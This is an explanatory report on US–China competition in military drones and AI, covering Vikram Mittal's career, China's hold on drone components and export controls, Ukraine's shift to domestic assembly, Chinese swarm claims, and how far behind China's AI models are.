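# Vikram Mittal on US–China competition in military AI and drone production

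## Who Vikram Mittal is and what is on record of his views

Vikram Mittal is a systems engineer who teaches at the United States Military Academy at West Point, serves in the Army Reserve and has written about aerospace and defence for Forbes since 2020. Drones became one of the main subjects in defence writing during those years. The United States and China are both trying to build cheap uncrewed aircraft in large numbers, and to write software that lets them fly and find targets with less human help. The two efforts are linked because much of the hardware comes from China, even when others use it. Chinese components and the commercial drones of DJI, the Chinese firm that leads the world market, are shaping the battlefield in Ukraine, as the military analyst Rob Lee discussed on the podcast ChinaTalk.

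Mittal's own views on China are harder to establish. They are most likely to appear in his Forbes columns, which were not available. The rest of his accessible record concerns vehicles, sensors and simulation, so there is no basis for saying whether he thinks China is ahead, how worried he is about Chinese parts, or what he would have the Pentagon buy. The arguments about China in the following sections are other people's, and where he teaches is not evidence that he shares them.

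### His career

In early November 2026, Mittal's West Point profile listed him as an associate professor in the Department of Systems Engineering and director of the systems engineering program. It also described him as a combat veteran and a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. A second West Point profile, evidently older, has him as a major and a "civilian advisor" to the same program, and his author page at IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, has him as an assistant professor. Those two pages apparently have not been updated since he was promoted.

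He trained as a mechanical engineer. According to a short biography from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, he earned a bachelor's degree in aeronautics at Caltech, a research master's at Oxford and, in 2009, a doctorate at MIT with work on how a fuel's octane number relates to engine performance. He then joined the Vehicles and Robotics Group at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, where his projects included power systems for robotic platforms. Power largely determines how far a robot can go and how much it can carry, and batteries come up again in the argument over Chinese parts.

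He has taught combat modelling, decision analysis, system design, vehicle dynamics and engines at West Point. The research interests on his profile are combat simulation, model-based systems engineering, robotics and engine knock (mistimed burning of fuel).

Systems engineering means designing a complicated system as a whole, which includes working out what it has to do, which parts will do it, how they connect, and what happens when one fails. In the model-based version, engineers keep the design as a set of linked diagrams instead of separate documents, so that they can trace a requirement to the part that meets it. Combat simulation means running a fight on a computer many times while changing one thing, such as whether an infantry platoon carries jammers, to see whether the platoon does better. It works well for comparing options but less well for predicting a war, because the simulated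 enemy does only what the modeller thought of.

### What he has published outside Forbes

The clearest argument under Mittal's own name is about hybrid engines for Army fighting vehicles, and it does not address drones or China. *Hybridization of US Army Combat Vehicles* (Mittal, Novoselich and Rodriguez, 2022), presented at a vehicle engineering congress in April of that year, credits hybrids with real benefits but identifies numerous technical challenges, including safety. It closes with a list of gaps that engineers would have to fill: the weight of the batteries, their volatility, and the power density of the engines (how much power an engine gives for its size or weight). Heavier batteries leave less weight for armour, and batteries that burn readily endanger the crew.

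Drones appear in his more recent work with cadets. The programme of West Point's *General Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference* (2026), held on 23 April, lists him as co-author of two projects. "Drone-Augmented Ground Sensors: A Model-Based Systems Engineering Approach to Area Denial", which he wrote with five co-authors, is about stopping an enemy from using a piece of ground. It competed for the Hollis Award, a prize for military operations research and systems analysis. The other project concerns autonomous bridges and rafts for getting an army across a river. Mittal also chaired the judges for the track on modelling and simulation for defence, where another team presented a simulation of anti-drone equipment for an infantry squad. The programme gives titles but no findings, so it shows only that he works on these subjects, alongside people for whom small drones are a routine design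 problem. Other projects on the same day's schedule included a system that detects small drones by their sound and a model of counter-drone defences.

*Designing Military Vehicles for a Battlefield Characterized by Drones* (Ells, Werntz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, gives a closer view of that design problem. It starts from the premise that small drones are now so common that engineers have to design every military vehicle with them in mind. The citation names the four cadets on Mittal's bridging project, followed by "et al." Mittal may well be among the unnamed authors, but since the citation doesn't confirm this, the paper counts as research by people who have worked with him, not as a statement of his own views.

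In this method, engineers list the vehicle's main jobs and break each one into a sequence of actions. For a floating bridge, the sequence might be driving to the bank, entering the water, linking up and carrying traffic. The engineers then war-game the sequence, asking at each phase how a drone could exploit the vehicle. They score each possible attack for likelihood and severity, combine the two scores into a risk index, and use the index to rank the vulnerabilities. They then derive new requirements from the ranking, first for how the vehicle must operate and then for the system itself.

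Once a physical design exists, Ells and colleagues make a second pass over the interfaces where parts join, because a small drone carries a small payload, which does the most damage at a joint. They tried the method on an autonomous pontoon bridge and identified several key vulnerabilities and corresponding new design requirements.

The procedure is sensible but has the usual weakness that its ranking is only as good as the judgments behind the scores. It bears only indirectly on the contest with China, because it ignores a drone's origin, and a cheap drone is a problem for a bridge wherever the drone was made. The paper does support the assumption behind the debate, that small drones are now enough of a threat to change the design of much larger and more expensive equipment.

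### The vocabulary

Writers on drones use a handful of terms loosely, and several disagreements turn out to be about the terms.

A first-person-view drone, or FPV, is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using its onboard camera, and it often carries an explosive. West Point AOG's *West Point Cadets Research Encrypting, Decoding Drone Feeds* (2026) explains that many FPVs use analogue cameras, which are affordable and less affected by jamming but also less secure. The armed forces focused on protecting digital communications and neglected analogue ones, and two cadets have been working on a way to encrypt the video.

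Attritable drones are cheap enough that a force can afford to lose them in large numbers. Whether a drone is attritable depends on its price relative to the force's budget, not on its size or type, so a drone that is attritable for the Pentagon may be too expensive for a smaller army to lose in large numbers.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to navigate, find targets or act without continuous human control. *Simulating autonomous drone behaviors in an anti-access area denial (A2AD) environment* (2024), which modelled drones sent against modern air defences, grades autonomy by the ability to act alone, cooperate and adapt. A drone sold as "autonomous" could have almost any combination of these abilities. One that flies itself home when it loses its signal, for example, has some ability to act alone but perhaps none to cooperate or adapt.

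A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so it needs a high score for cooperation on the three-way grading. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, and neither is a light show in which each drone follows a preprogrammed path. Videos released by either country's armed forces may therefore show many drones flying together without showing a swarm.

The main argument for making low-cost drones autonomous is that they can operate without a radio link. A remotely piloted drone needs one, and an enemy will try to cut it. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* describes fully autonomous weapons as attritable and designed to complete missions without human control where communications are impossible. It calls such weapons necessary for the American defence of Taiwan. That conclusion is open to dispute, since it depends on how well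 the weapons work and on what people are willing to let a machine decide.

Component dependence means relying on foreign motors, magnets, batteries, sensors or chips, even when final assembly happens at home. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian industry and research to military needs. It blurs the line between a company that makes camera drones and one that matters to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

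### Three questions that people treat as one

The question "Who is ahead in drones?" combines three questions that may have different answers: who can make the most drones, who controls the parts, and who has the better autonomy software.

In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, that the United States was playing catch-up on drones but had a lead over China in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* (2026). He put American output under the previous administration at about 1,000 drones. If he is right, the United States trails in drone production but leads in at least some of the software, and a single ranking would hide both facts.

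Both halves of his statement call for caution. An official describing his predecessors' record has a reason to pick a low number, and 1,000 can hardly cover every drone that American firms built in those years, so he presumably meant a narrower military category. Figures in this field generally deserve suspicion. When the host of ChinaTalk raised the common claim that drones cause 70% of battlefield casualties, Lee questioned any statistic without a clear source, because such numbers shape how people see modern war.

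A lead in AI does not automatically give a country a lead in drone autonomy. The strongest AI models run in data centres, but a drone has to rely on a small chip and a small battery, often while someone is jamming it. The military also has to get good software to its soldiers. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks in the American military's adoption of AI: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and oversight. A country with better software could still field less autonomy than its rival if it fails to overcome most of these bottlenecks.

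Michael's comparison also leaves out the supply of parts, which can undo a lead in production. If an American factory tripled its output of FPVs next year using Chinese motors and magnets, its production figures would look excellent until Beijing stopped the shipments. To find this weakness, somebody has to take the drone apart and ask where each piece came from, whether anyone else makes it, at what price, and how long a switch would take, because a count of finished drones cannot reveal it.

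The three are connected. Chinese parts are often cheaper, so a force that gives them up may find that its drones cost more and that it can afford to lose fewer of them. Autonomy software needs sensors and chips to run on, so competition in software also depends on components. Better autonomy might let a force do more with fewer drones, if each pilot can look after several or if more of them get through the jamming. How far autonomy can make up for smaller numbers is an open question, and it matters a good deal to the United States, whose claimed advantage is in software, while the supply chain for hardware leads back to China for now.

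## China's hold on commercial drones and their parts

The argument that China's drone business gives it a military advantage depends on four claims: Chinese firms make most of the world's commercial drones, other countries' drones need Chinese parts, Beijing can withhold those parts, and Chinese civilian factories can switch to making weapons. The evidence is weaker for the later claims.

### DJI's market and its prices

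DJI recently held over two-thirds of the world market, according to studies cited in AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). DroneDJ's *DJI named top commercial drone maker with 70% market share* (2020) had already reported an industry estimate that DJI held 70% to 80% of the worldwide commercial sector.

DJI held roughly 80% of the US consumer and commercial drone market when regulators blocked its new models in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *The US has banned the world's best drones*. DroneXL (2026) reported research in which DJI drones accounted for 96% of detected US drone operations, and drones from Skydio, the largest American maker, accounted for 1%. The research counted flights rather than sales, and most of the flights involved a type of small camera drone that Skydio doesn't make.

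DJI makes millions of drones a year, while Skydio makes thousands. DJI can therefore spread the cost of designing a camera or tooling a factory over many more drones, and it can bargain harder for parts. Its supply chain is also close by in Shenzhen. The Next Web reports that Chinese firms deliver motors and batteries in weeks, while American suppliers take six months or longer. DJI's drones for police and businesses cost $2,000 to $5,000, compared with $10,000 to $30,000 for American ones.

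Better equipment accounts for part of that price gap. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, compares two quadcopters that reached Ukraine in 2022. The American Golden Eagle cost $14,800 and DJI's Mavic 3T about $5,000. Their thermal cameras had the same resolution, but the Golden Eagle's was more sensitive, and the drone also had strong encryption and a body built to military standards.

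The Next Web oversimplifies when it attributes DJI's low prices to scale and rules out dumping and subsidy. Tollast mentions allegations that Chinese dumping cut drone prices by 70% in 2015. He also cites an estimate that a plant for older types of chip costs 20% more to run in Taiwan than in China, partly because China pays higher subsidies.

A large share of the commercial drone market does not by itself supply China's military. DJI Agriculture (2026) reports that more than 600,000 of its farm drones are in use in over 100 countries, but Beijing can't requisition the ones abroad. It might requisition farm drones within China, which had an estimated 251,000 in 2024, according to Tollast. In a war, the factories and suppliers that made the drones would matter more than the drones themselves.

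### Taking a quadcopter apart

A small quadcopter has a frame, four motors, a speed controller that feeds them current, a flight controller that turns the pilot's commands into thrust, a battery, a camera and a radio.

The motors need strong permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each small motor uses 5 to 15 grams of them, or 20 to 60 grams per quadcopter. China produces about 90% of the world's supply of these magnets. Mining rare earths elsewhere doesn't end the dependence on China, because environmental and capital costs drove the finishing steps there two decades ago.

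Drones need modest quantities of magnets. Tollast and a drone expert he interviewed estimate that all the drones Ukraine and NATO have announced plans to buy could require about 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027, almost 30% of Europe's annual production. A single wind turbine can need several hundred kilograms. In an emergency, governments could presumably put drones ahead of wind farms, but in peacetime drone makers are minor customers who compete with carmakers for supply.

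The rest of a single motor is easy to make, and hobbyists build motors by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American parts maker Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors at the right cost, which Chinese manufacturers have spent 30 years learning to do.

China dominates battery cells more than any other drone part. It makes about 99% of the lithium-ion cells in consumer and commercial drones, according to The Next Web. It also refines roughly two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite used in battery anodes, according to CSIS. A new cell factory elsewhere may therefore still have to buy Chinese materials.

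Chips are harder to trace. Many flight controllers, including many that comply with the American ban on Chinese parts in military drones, use a processor from STMicroelectronics. This European company has recently expanded production in China to keep its costs down. In a 2024 American survey that Tollast cites, 44% of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. Flight controllers use old, cheap types of chip that Taiwan can also make, so the main obstacle to replacing Chinese chips is price. In 2025, a compliant flight controller and matching speed controller together cost over $180, compared with about $70 for a similar Chinese set.

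China's hold is weaker on ordinary cameras. Sony supplies sensors for compliant drones and is moving 90% of its camera production from China to Thailand. Drones need thermal cameras at night. CSIS says the infrared detectors in these cameras come from a handful of Western plants that would need years to expand, but the lenses use germanium, a material whose supply China dominates. DJI once held the market for gimbals, the mounts that keep a camera steady, but Gremsy, a Vietnamese firm, now makes them as well.

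CSIS claims that every drone in the Ukraine war depends on China. That is probably close to true because of magnets and battery cells. Buyers cut off from Chinese cells mostly have no other supplier, though they can get cameras elsewhere.

### What Beijing has restricted so far

China began controlling exports of germanium and graphite in 2023 and of drone components in September 2024. A Ukrainian camera maker recalled in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds drone parts at home as China weaponizes supply chain* that before the 2023 controls, he could order germanium on Alibaba and have it in Kyiv two weeks later.

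In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio and barred Chinese manufacturers from selling to it. Accounts of the damage differ. David Zaikin, a defence consultant, wrote in Stars and Stripes that one official phone call to a battery supplier halted the company overnight. The Kyiv Independent described backlogs and focused more on motors, and Tollast dates the loss of batteries to December. Skydio survived and announced a $3.5 billion expansion in April 2026.

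China's next controls reached further up the supply chain. After it tightened restrictions on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) in June 2025, shipments of infrared sensors to the United States fell by an estimated 60%, and the price of a module rose from about $400 to more than $1,500. Zaikin cites unnamed industry sources for these figures. In November 2025 Beijing required licences for more than 20 categories of rare-earth equipment, and its approval for re-exports from any country of products containing Chinese rare earths. It then paused these measures for a year under a trade truce.

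On 5 August 2026 China announced that it would review exports of drones, key components and related technology to the United States case by case, in retaliation for American measures including the ban on new Chinese drone models, according to Associated Press' *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (2026). *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, added that these exports would not qualify for easier licensing.

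The newest controls took effect on 18 November 2026 and do not single out one country. Chen (2026) lists the thresholds in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, an article for the state-run Global Times. Exporters need a licence for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts, and certain radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can cope with strong gusts get a simpler procedure. The rules thus tighten oversight of long-range aircraft and make common commercial models easier to sell.

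These rules also affect Russia. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reported that the rules cover some engines used in the Shahed attack drones that Russia assembles, and certain electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked Beijing but said the list still omitted some critical parts.

Exports can continue under a licence requirement, and Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) quotes a promise to approve applications that meet the rules. But officials decide on each buyer, so they can slow shipments without announcing anything. The Central Military Commission's equipment department issued the November rules with two other bodies, which suggests that the armed forces have some say.

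### Ukraine moved assembly home and kept importing parts

Ukraine's experience is the best evidence of how such controls can affect a country at war. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Cat Buchatskiy, an analyst at the Ukrainian military research group Snake Island, says Ukraine had about 3,000 drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, 99% of them imported whole from China. By 2026 it was assembling 99% of its drones at home and could make up to 5 million FPVs a year. The biggest FPV makers took two to three years to reach volume production.

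Home assembly has a military benefit besides independence. Front-line units routinely take new drones apart and refit them, nearly always changing the video transmitter, because no factory can predict which frequencies will work when a drone arrives.

Imports then shifted from whole drones to components. How much of a Ukrainian drone is still Chinese is disputed. Zaikin cites an official figure of 38% and a figure of 85% from TAF Industries, a large producer, but does not explain how either was calculated. The figures may measure different things, since a motor wound in Ukraine around Chinese magnets could be counted as Ukrainian or Chinese. Only 5% of the firms in the industry's main association use no Chinese components.

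Low prices keep Ukraine dependent on Chinese parts. Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that Chinese pricing makes it much more attractive to buy a finished motor than the materials to build one, and she believes China does this on purpose, to stop Ukraine from learning to make its own. She may be right, but a factory that buys magnets by the tonne would undercut a small Ukrainian workshop even without instructions from Beijing.

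The controls have made Chinese drones harder for Ukraine to get but haven't cut off the supply. Its government can't buy DJI Mavics in bulk, so volunteers buy them in small lots, and Buchatskiy says the shortage leaves parts of the front unwatched and gets people killed. Chinese sellers trade through shell companies, which close when somebody exposes them and reopen under new names. Russia has had an easier time buying from China. According to Tollast, direct Chinese drone shipments to Russia in the first half of 2024 were worth $14.5 million, 72 times Kyiv's direct purchases, though that ratio excludes anything either side bought through third countries. China has also let Russian firms buy entire assembly lines and move them to Russia.

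Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that Ukraine is an imperfect comparison for a war over Taiwan, since China has been willing to let Ukraine have perhaps 70% or 80% of what it needs. Buchatskiy thinks Beijing does not want Ukraine to lose, because the fighting weakens Russia and keeps it dependent on China. China would have no such reason to supply the United States if the two were at war, so Ukraine's experience probably understates the effect of a full cut-off.

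### Buyers are finding other suppliers

Each restriction also gives buyers a reason to look for suppliers outside China, and many have. Skydio expects more than $1 billion of its planned spending to go to American suppliers. Rotor Lab, an Australian firm, has started supplying compliant FPV motors. Ukraine makes some of its own flight controllers and buys others from Taiwan. It has more than 40 component manufacturers, though Buchatskiy could not vouch for their scale. One of them, Oko, builds thermal cameras around European sensors.

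Some cheap Chinese parts are also of poor quality. The Kyiv Independent reported that a brigade had asked two developers in Kharkiv to fix thousands of imported Chinese drones with faulty video transmitters. The developers' own drones cost $300 to $600, less than the off-the-shelf models they compete with, and they had begun buying motors from a Ukrainian supplier.

People in the industry told Tollast that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. The price of a whole drone would rise by a smaller factor. The compliant controllers described above would add about $110 to a $500 FPV, or roughly a fifth, but similar increases for the motors, battery and camera would raise the price further.

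Time is the more serious difficulty. According to The Next Web, a rare-earth processing plant takes three to five years to build and a battery-cell factory two to four. The publication does not expect American suppliers to reach the scale needed for a competitive consumer industry before the end of the decade. Some alternative suppliers also depend on Chinese materials. South Korea, for instance, makes infrared sensors for drones but relies on Chinese germanium. China's leverage will probably shrink as Beijing uses it, but slowly enough to matter in any war that starts in the next few years.

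### Could China make a billion armed drones a year?

Feldmann and Keselman (2025) argue in *Factories First*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then produce a billion armed drones annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They calculate that this would take less than 1% of China's assembly capacity, less than 5% of its battery output and a fraction of its circuit-board capacity. Martin Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Gene Keselman, a lecturer at MIT, want to persuade Washington to place enormous orders of its own.

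The drone they have in mind is very simple, with about ten parts (counting the motors as one subsystem) and a body made of two moulded plastic shells that weigh about a pound. At 250 watt-hours each, a billion drones would need roughly 0.25 terawatt-hours of battery cells.

They do not show their calculation for China, and the figures they give raise doubts. If 0.25 terawatt-hours is less than 5% of China's battery output, that output must exceed 5 terawatt-hours a year, more than six times the capacity they expect the United States to have. If the output were 2 terawatt-hours, the drones would use an eighth of it. In their example of American assembly, they compare a billion ten-part drones with 300 billion car parts and get about 1%, but the correct figure is 3.3%. Counting parts is also a crude measure of assembly work, and it ignores testing.

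Magnets could be a tighter limit than plastic or labour. Based on CSIS's figures, a billion quadcopters with four motors each would need 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes of magnets, ten to thirty times what Tollast expected Europe to make in 2025. China is best placed to supply that much, but doing so would affect carmakers and wind-turbine builders, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that the rest of the economy would carry on as before.

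Feldmann and Keselman also don't mention explosives. At half a kilogram per drone, a billion drones would need 500,000 tonnes of explosives and a billion fuses, and a factory that moulds plastic or assembles phones can't make either.

China would also need crews to fly the drones. A billion a year is about 2.7 million a day, which would require about 270,000 crews if each launched ten a day. The article avoids this problem by assuming autonomous swarms, but Tollast found in late 2025 that only a small percentage of the tactical drones in Ukraine could lock on to a target by themselves. He also reports that FPV sorties typically succeed about 30% of the time. At that rate, a billion drones would make 300 million successful strikes a year, far more than the number of targets any enemy has.

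Transport would further reduce the number of usable drones. FPV drones in Ukraine threaten troops and vehicles 5 to 20 kilometres beyond the front, or more than 40 with radio relays, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Ships or larger aircraft would have to carry small drones most of the way, under attack, and troops would have to store the drones and keep the drones' radios up to date until they were needed.

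The estimate of a billion drones a year is best read as a rough measure of spare factory capacity, not as a forecast of what the PLA could use. Even if it is a hundred times too high, China could still make 10 million drones a year, twice Ukraine's capacity for FPVs.

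## China's military drones and autonomy programmes

China could build small drones by the million, but nearly all such drones still need a pilot and a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies from near the target. As the drone approaches, it gets closer to the jammer and farther from its pilot, so the link tends to fail late in the flight, when the pilot most needs to see. An enemy can also jam GPS, whose signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, or send false GPS signals that lead the drone to the wrong place (spoofing).

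Pilots can avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it instead of by radio. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes a growing number of these drones in Ukraine. However, the cable adds weight and limits range, and every drone still needs a pilot. The alternative is to make the drone autonomous enough to finish its mission after the link fails.

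### What a drone has to do without its pilot

Once a drone loses its link, it has to work out where it is. It can estimate its position by adding up the turns and accelerations its inertial sensors measure, but small errors accumulate. A camera can correct them by matching the ground below to stored satellite images. According to Steckler, this works best for aircraft that fly high, because low-flying FPVs have no equivalent set of images. Poor visibility and fast-changing surroundings also make matching harder. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, each of which adds weight and drains the battery.

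The drone then has to recognise a target. Computer vision, software that identifies objects in images, is reasonably good at spotting categories of military equipment that its developers defined in advance. It has more trouble with context, such as telling a working tank from a wreck or a soldier from a civilian. Deception makes recognition harder still. Russian and Ukrainian troops put out inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees.

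Drones that attack as a group also have to coordinate, so that three of them don't hit the same truck while another drives away. They normally do this by radio, which gives the enemy another link to jam. Engineers have made the most progress on the last step, the strike itself, in which a drone steers into a target that may be moving.

### From terminal guidance to swarms

In terminal guidance, a person flies the drone, finds the target and selects it, and software keeps the drone heading for that target if the link then drops. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a CSIS finding from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise.

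If those rates applied to a $500 FPV with a $300 module, the cost per drone that reaches its target would fall from about $3,300 to about $1,100. With Tollast's figure of 30% for typical FPV sorties, the saving would be smaller, at about a third. The module pays for itself in both cases and also saves pilots' time.

A more autonomous drone flies to an area and attacks whatever fits a category, such as tanks. A person chooses the area and the category, but nobody looks at the target before the drone hits it, so a recognition error can kill the wrong people. In a swarm that divides its own tasks, a person might give the group a goal, and the software would decide which drones search, which strike and which replace losses.

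Steckler reports that every unmanned system used by either army in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and that in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". His remark carries some weight because the firm sells autonomy. Around the end of 2024, the Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons American planners want for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from maturity.

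### Chinese swarms on state television

China's best-known drone swarm comes from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CETC claims that one person can control 96 of its drones, according to *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, Hosford's (2026) article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In a video from the state broadcaster CCTV, CETC engineers said the drones could complete their mission together "even with zero signal" and operate without human control.

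CCTV also showed a swarm system named Atlas on 25 March 2026. Each launcher holds 48 drones and each command system coordinates 96, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, a June 2026 study from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. The matching number suggests that Atlas and CETC's swarm are the same system, with two launchers for each command vehicle.

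"Zero signal" could mean that the drones lose contact with the operator but can still communicate with one another, which would let them share what they detect and reassign targets. It could also mean that they lose all radio contact, so each one has to follow a plan it received before launch or estimate what the others are doing from its own camera feed. The second would be a much greater achievement, but it isn't clear from the engineers' words which they meant.

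Television footage can show that the launcher works and that the drones fly together, but not whether anyone was jamming them, who chose the targets or how many earlier attempts failed. Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone sector make CETC's more credible. Those claims do suggest that the skills are widespread in China, but the firms making the claims also have products to sell, and neither the claims nor the footage shows how the drones would perform against a competent enemy.

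Claims about the Jiutian, a large drone that carries smaller ones, deserve even more caution. The state aircraft maker AVIC unveiled it at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, cites Chinese reports that the Jiutian launched 200 micro-drones in live tests in Syria and that 95% of the formation held together under heavy interference. The article's source is a post on Baijiahao, a Chinese publishing platform, and Chinese sources that ISW cited in December 2025 put the Jiutian's capacity at 100 drones. Staying in formation is also much easier than finding targets.

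Some of China's other programmes depend less on new autonomy. The Wing Loong-2 and CH-4 are large reconnaissance and strike drones that resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper. The *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult that Chinese sources call a "drone carrier", began sea trials in November 2025. Reuters reported in March 2026 that China had converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighter jets into one-way attack drones. This claim is easier to believe than the claims about swarms because the converted jets can follow a route on autopilot without having to cooperate.

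### Military-civil fusion in practice

Small private firms are developing some of the same technology. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertises a module with "autonomous target recognition" for a 10-inch quadcopter it calls an "AI visual strike" FPV. Hosford finds it hard to imagine a civilian market for this and thinks the company is probably seeking PLA contracts. Other Chinese product literature he examined advertises a 100-kilometre data link and a radar-absorbing coating, and gives the coating's recommended thickness for each use.

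Military-civil fusion seems to work partly through ordinary sales. A company adapts parts from the commercial drone business, displays them alongside products for farmers and surveyors, and hopes the armed forces will buy. The PLA can look over many designs without paying to develop each one. But a catalogue entry doesn't prove a sale, and the buyer of a strike module might be a foreign army. It is also unclear how well Shuotai's module works and whether it selects targets itself or only follows one the pilot has chosen.

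### Is the PLA learning the wrong lessons?

ISW argues that China's earlier investments are skewing the lessons the PLA draws from Ukraine and the Middle East. PLA-affiliated researchers filed their first known patent application for swarm technology in 2009. In 2020 Xi Jinping made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, a major priority, and by 2021 the PLA had identified swarms as a field in which it could overtake the United States. It also spent heavily on large reconnaissance drones. In the wars that followed, cheap, simple drones did most of the damage and AI-enabled swarms hardly appeared.

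According to ISW, parts of the PLA think those wars confirm the earlier plan. In March 2026 its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, praised Rubikon, Russia's drone warfare centre, without discussing the cheap drones it uses. Another commentary cited expensive American drones to argue that unmanned warfare doesn't necessarily cost less. A third acknowledged that jamming limits drones in Ukraine but concluded that AI would overcome it and that swarms were the next stage.

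ISW partly blames politics. Xi has expelled more than 100 officials since 2022, and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has shrunk from seven members to two. Officers therefore have good reason not to question a policy Xi has endorsed.

However, other Chinese military writers have paid close attention to cheap drones. Cheung and McReynolds, who surveyed research by PLA units and defence institutes a year earlier, found that analysts considered FPVs one of the war's most important tactical developments. These writers also recommend resistance to jamming, including through fibre-optic guidance. They disagree about whether AI should be central to future operations or only a supporting tool, so there was at least some room for debate before the latest purges.

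One detail in their survey helps ISW's case. Cheung and McReynolds list the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, as evidence that swarm tactics have been validated in combat. Russia sends Shaheds in large groups, but they fly preset routes and so aren't a swarm. If the Chinese researchers also took the Shahed as support for swarm tactics, they were relying on a weapon that mostly shows the value of numbers.

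The J-6 conversions don't fit easily into ISW's argument that the PLA is attached to swarms, though ISW counts them as evidence for it. An old jet on a one-way flight is expendable, and using a couple of hundred of them to exhaust an enemy's interceptors looks a lot like how Russia and Iran use Shaheds.

Geography also gives the PLA good reasons to want longer-range drones and large ships to carry them. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers can launch FPVs from trenches because they share a land front, but the PLA would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is too wide for ordinary FPVs. ISW itself thinks the PLA probably intends its swarms to wear down air defences in Taiwan or at American bases before missiles arrive. ISW's critique is more convincing for the fighting after a landing, when Chinese infantry would need FPVs and people who can fly them.

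ISW doesn't claim to have reviewed everything the PLA has written, and it allows that the Chinese approach may turn out to be better. If the PLA changed course, ISW would expect it to use FPVs regularly in exercises, train operators in large numbers and form FPV companies in army brigades. China's factories could supply the drones at short notice, but training the operators would take longer. The PLA has clearly noticed the importance of cheap drones, but there is much less evidence that it has reorganised its forces around them.

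### How far behind are China's AI models?

Emil Michael claimed in November that the United States leads in AI, Hindustan Times reported. Public tests of large models support his claim but also show that the lead is short. They mostly compare American closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone, including the PLA, can download and run on their own computers.

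*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

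The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, or 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access. After the weights' release, it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 23 October, Kimi scored higher than all but one American model on another index, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

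These measurements leave out models that companies keep private, so the true American lead could be longer. But Steckler points out that the US Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test, and by that standard three or four months is very little time.

### Why the lead may not reach a cheap drone

The small chip and battery on a cheap drone limit what its software can do. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Models that reason before acting are too slow for a drone closing on a moving vehicle. Larger aircraft could carry better computers, but they would cost more, so a force could afford to lose fewer aircraft.

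Military autonomy is also limited by a lack of training data. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places its cars serve, and it still uses remote staff to help cars in difficult situations. Nobody has comparable footage of a war over Taiwan. The Belfer Center warns that American intelligence on PLA exercises is too limited to train autonomous weapons for a large conflict, and it recommends filling the gap with synthetic data. China hasn't fought such a war either. Ukraine and Russia trail the United States and China in large AI models but have far more experience of what drone cameras record in combat.

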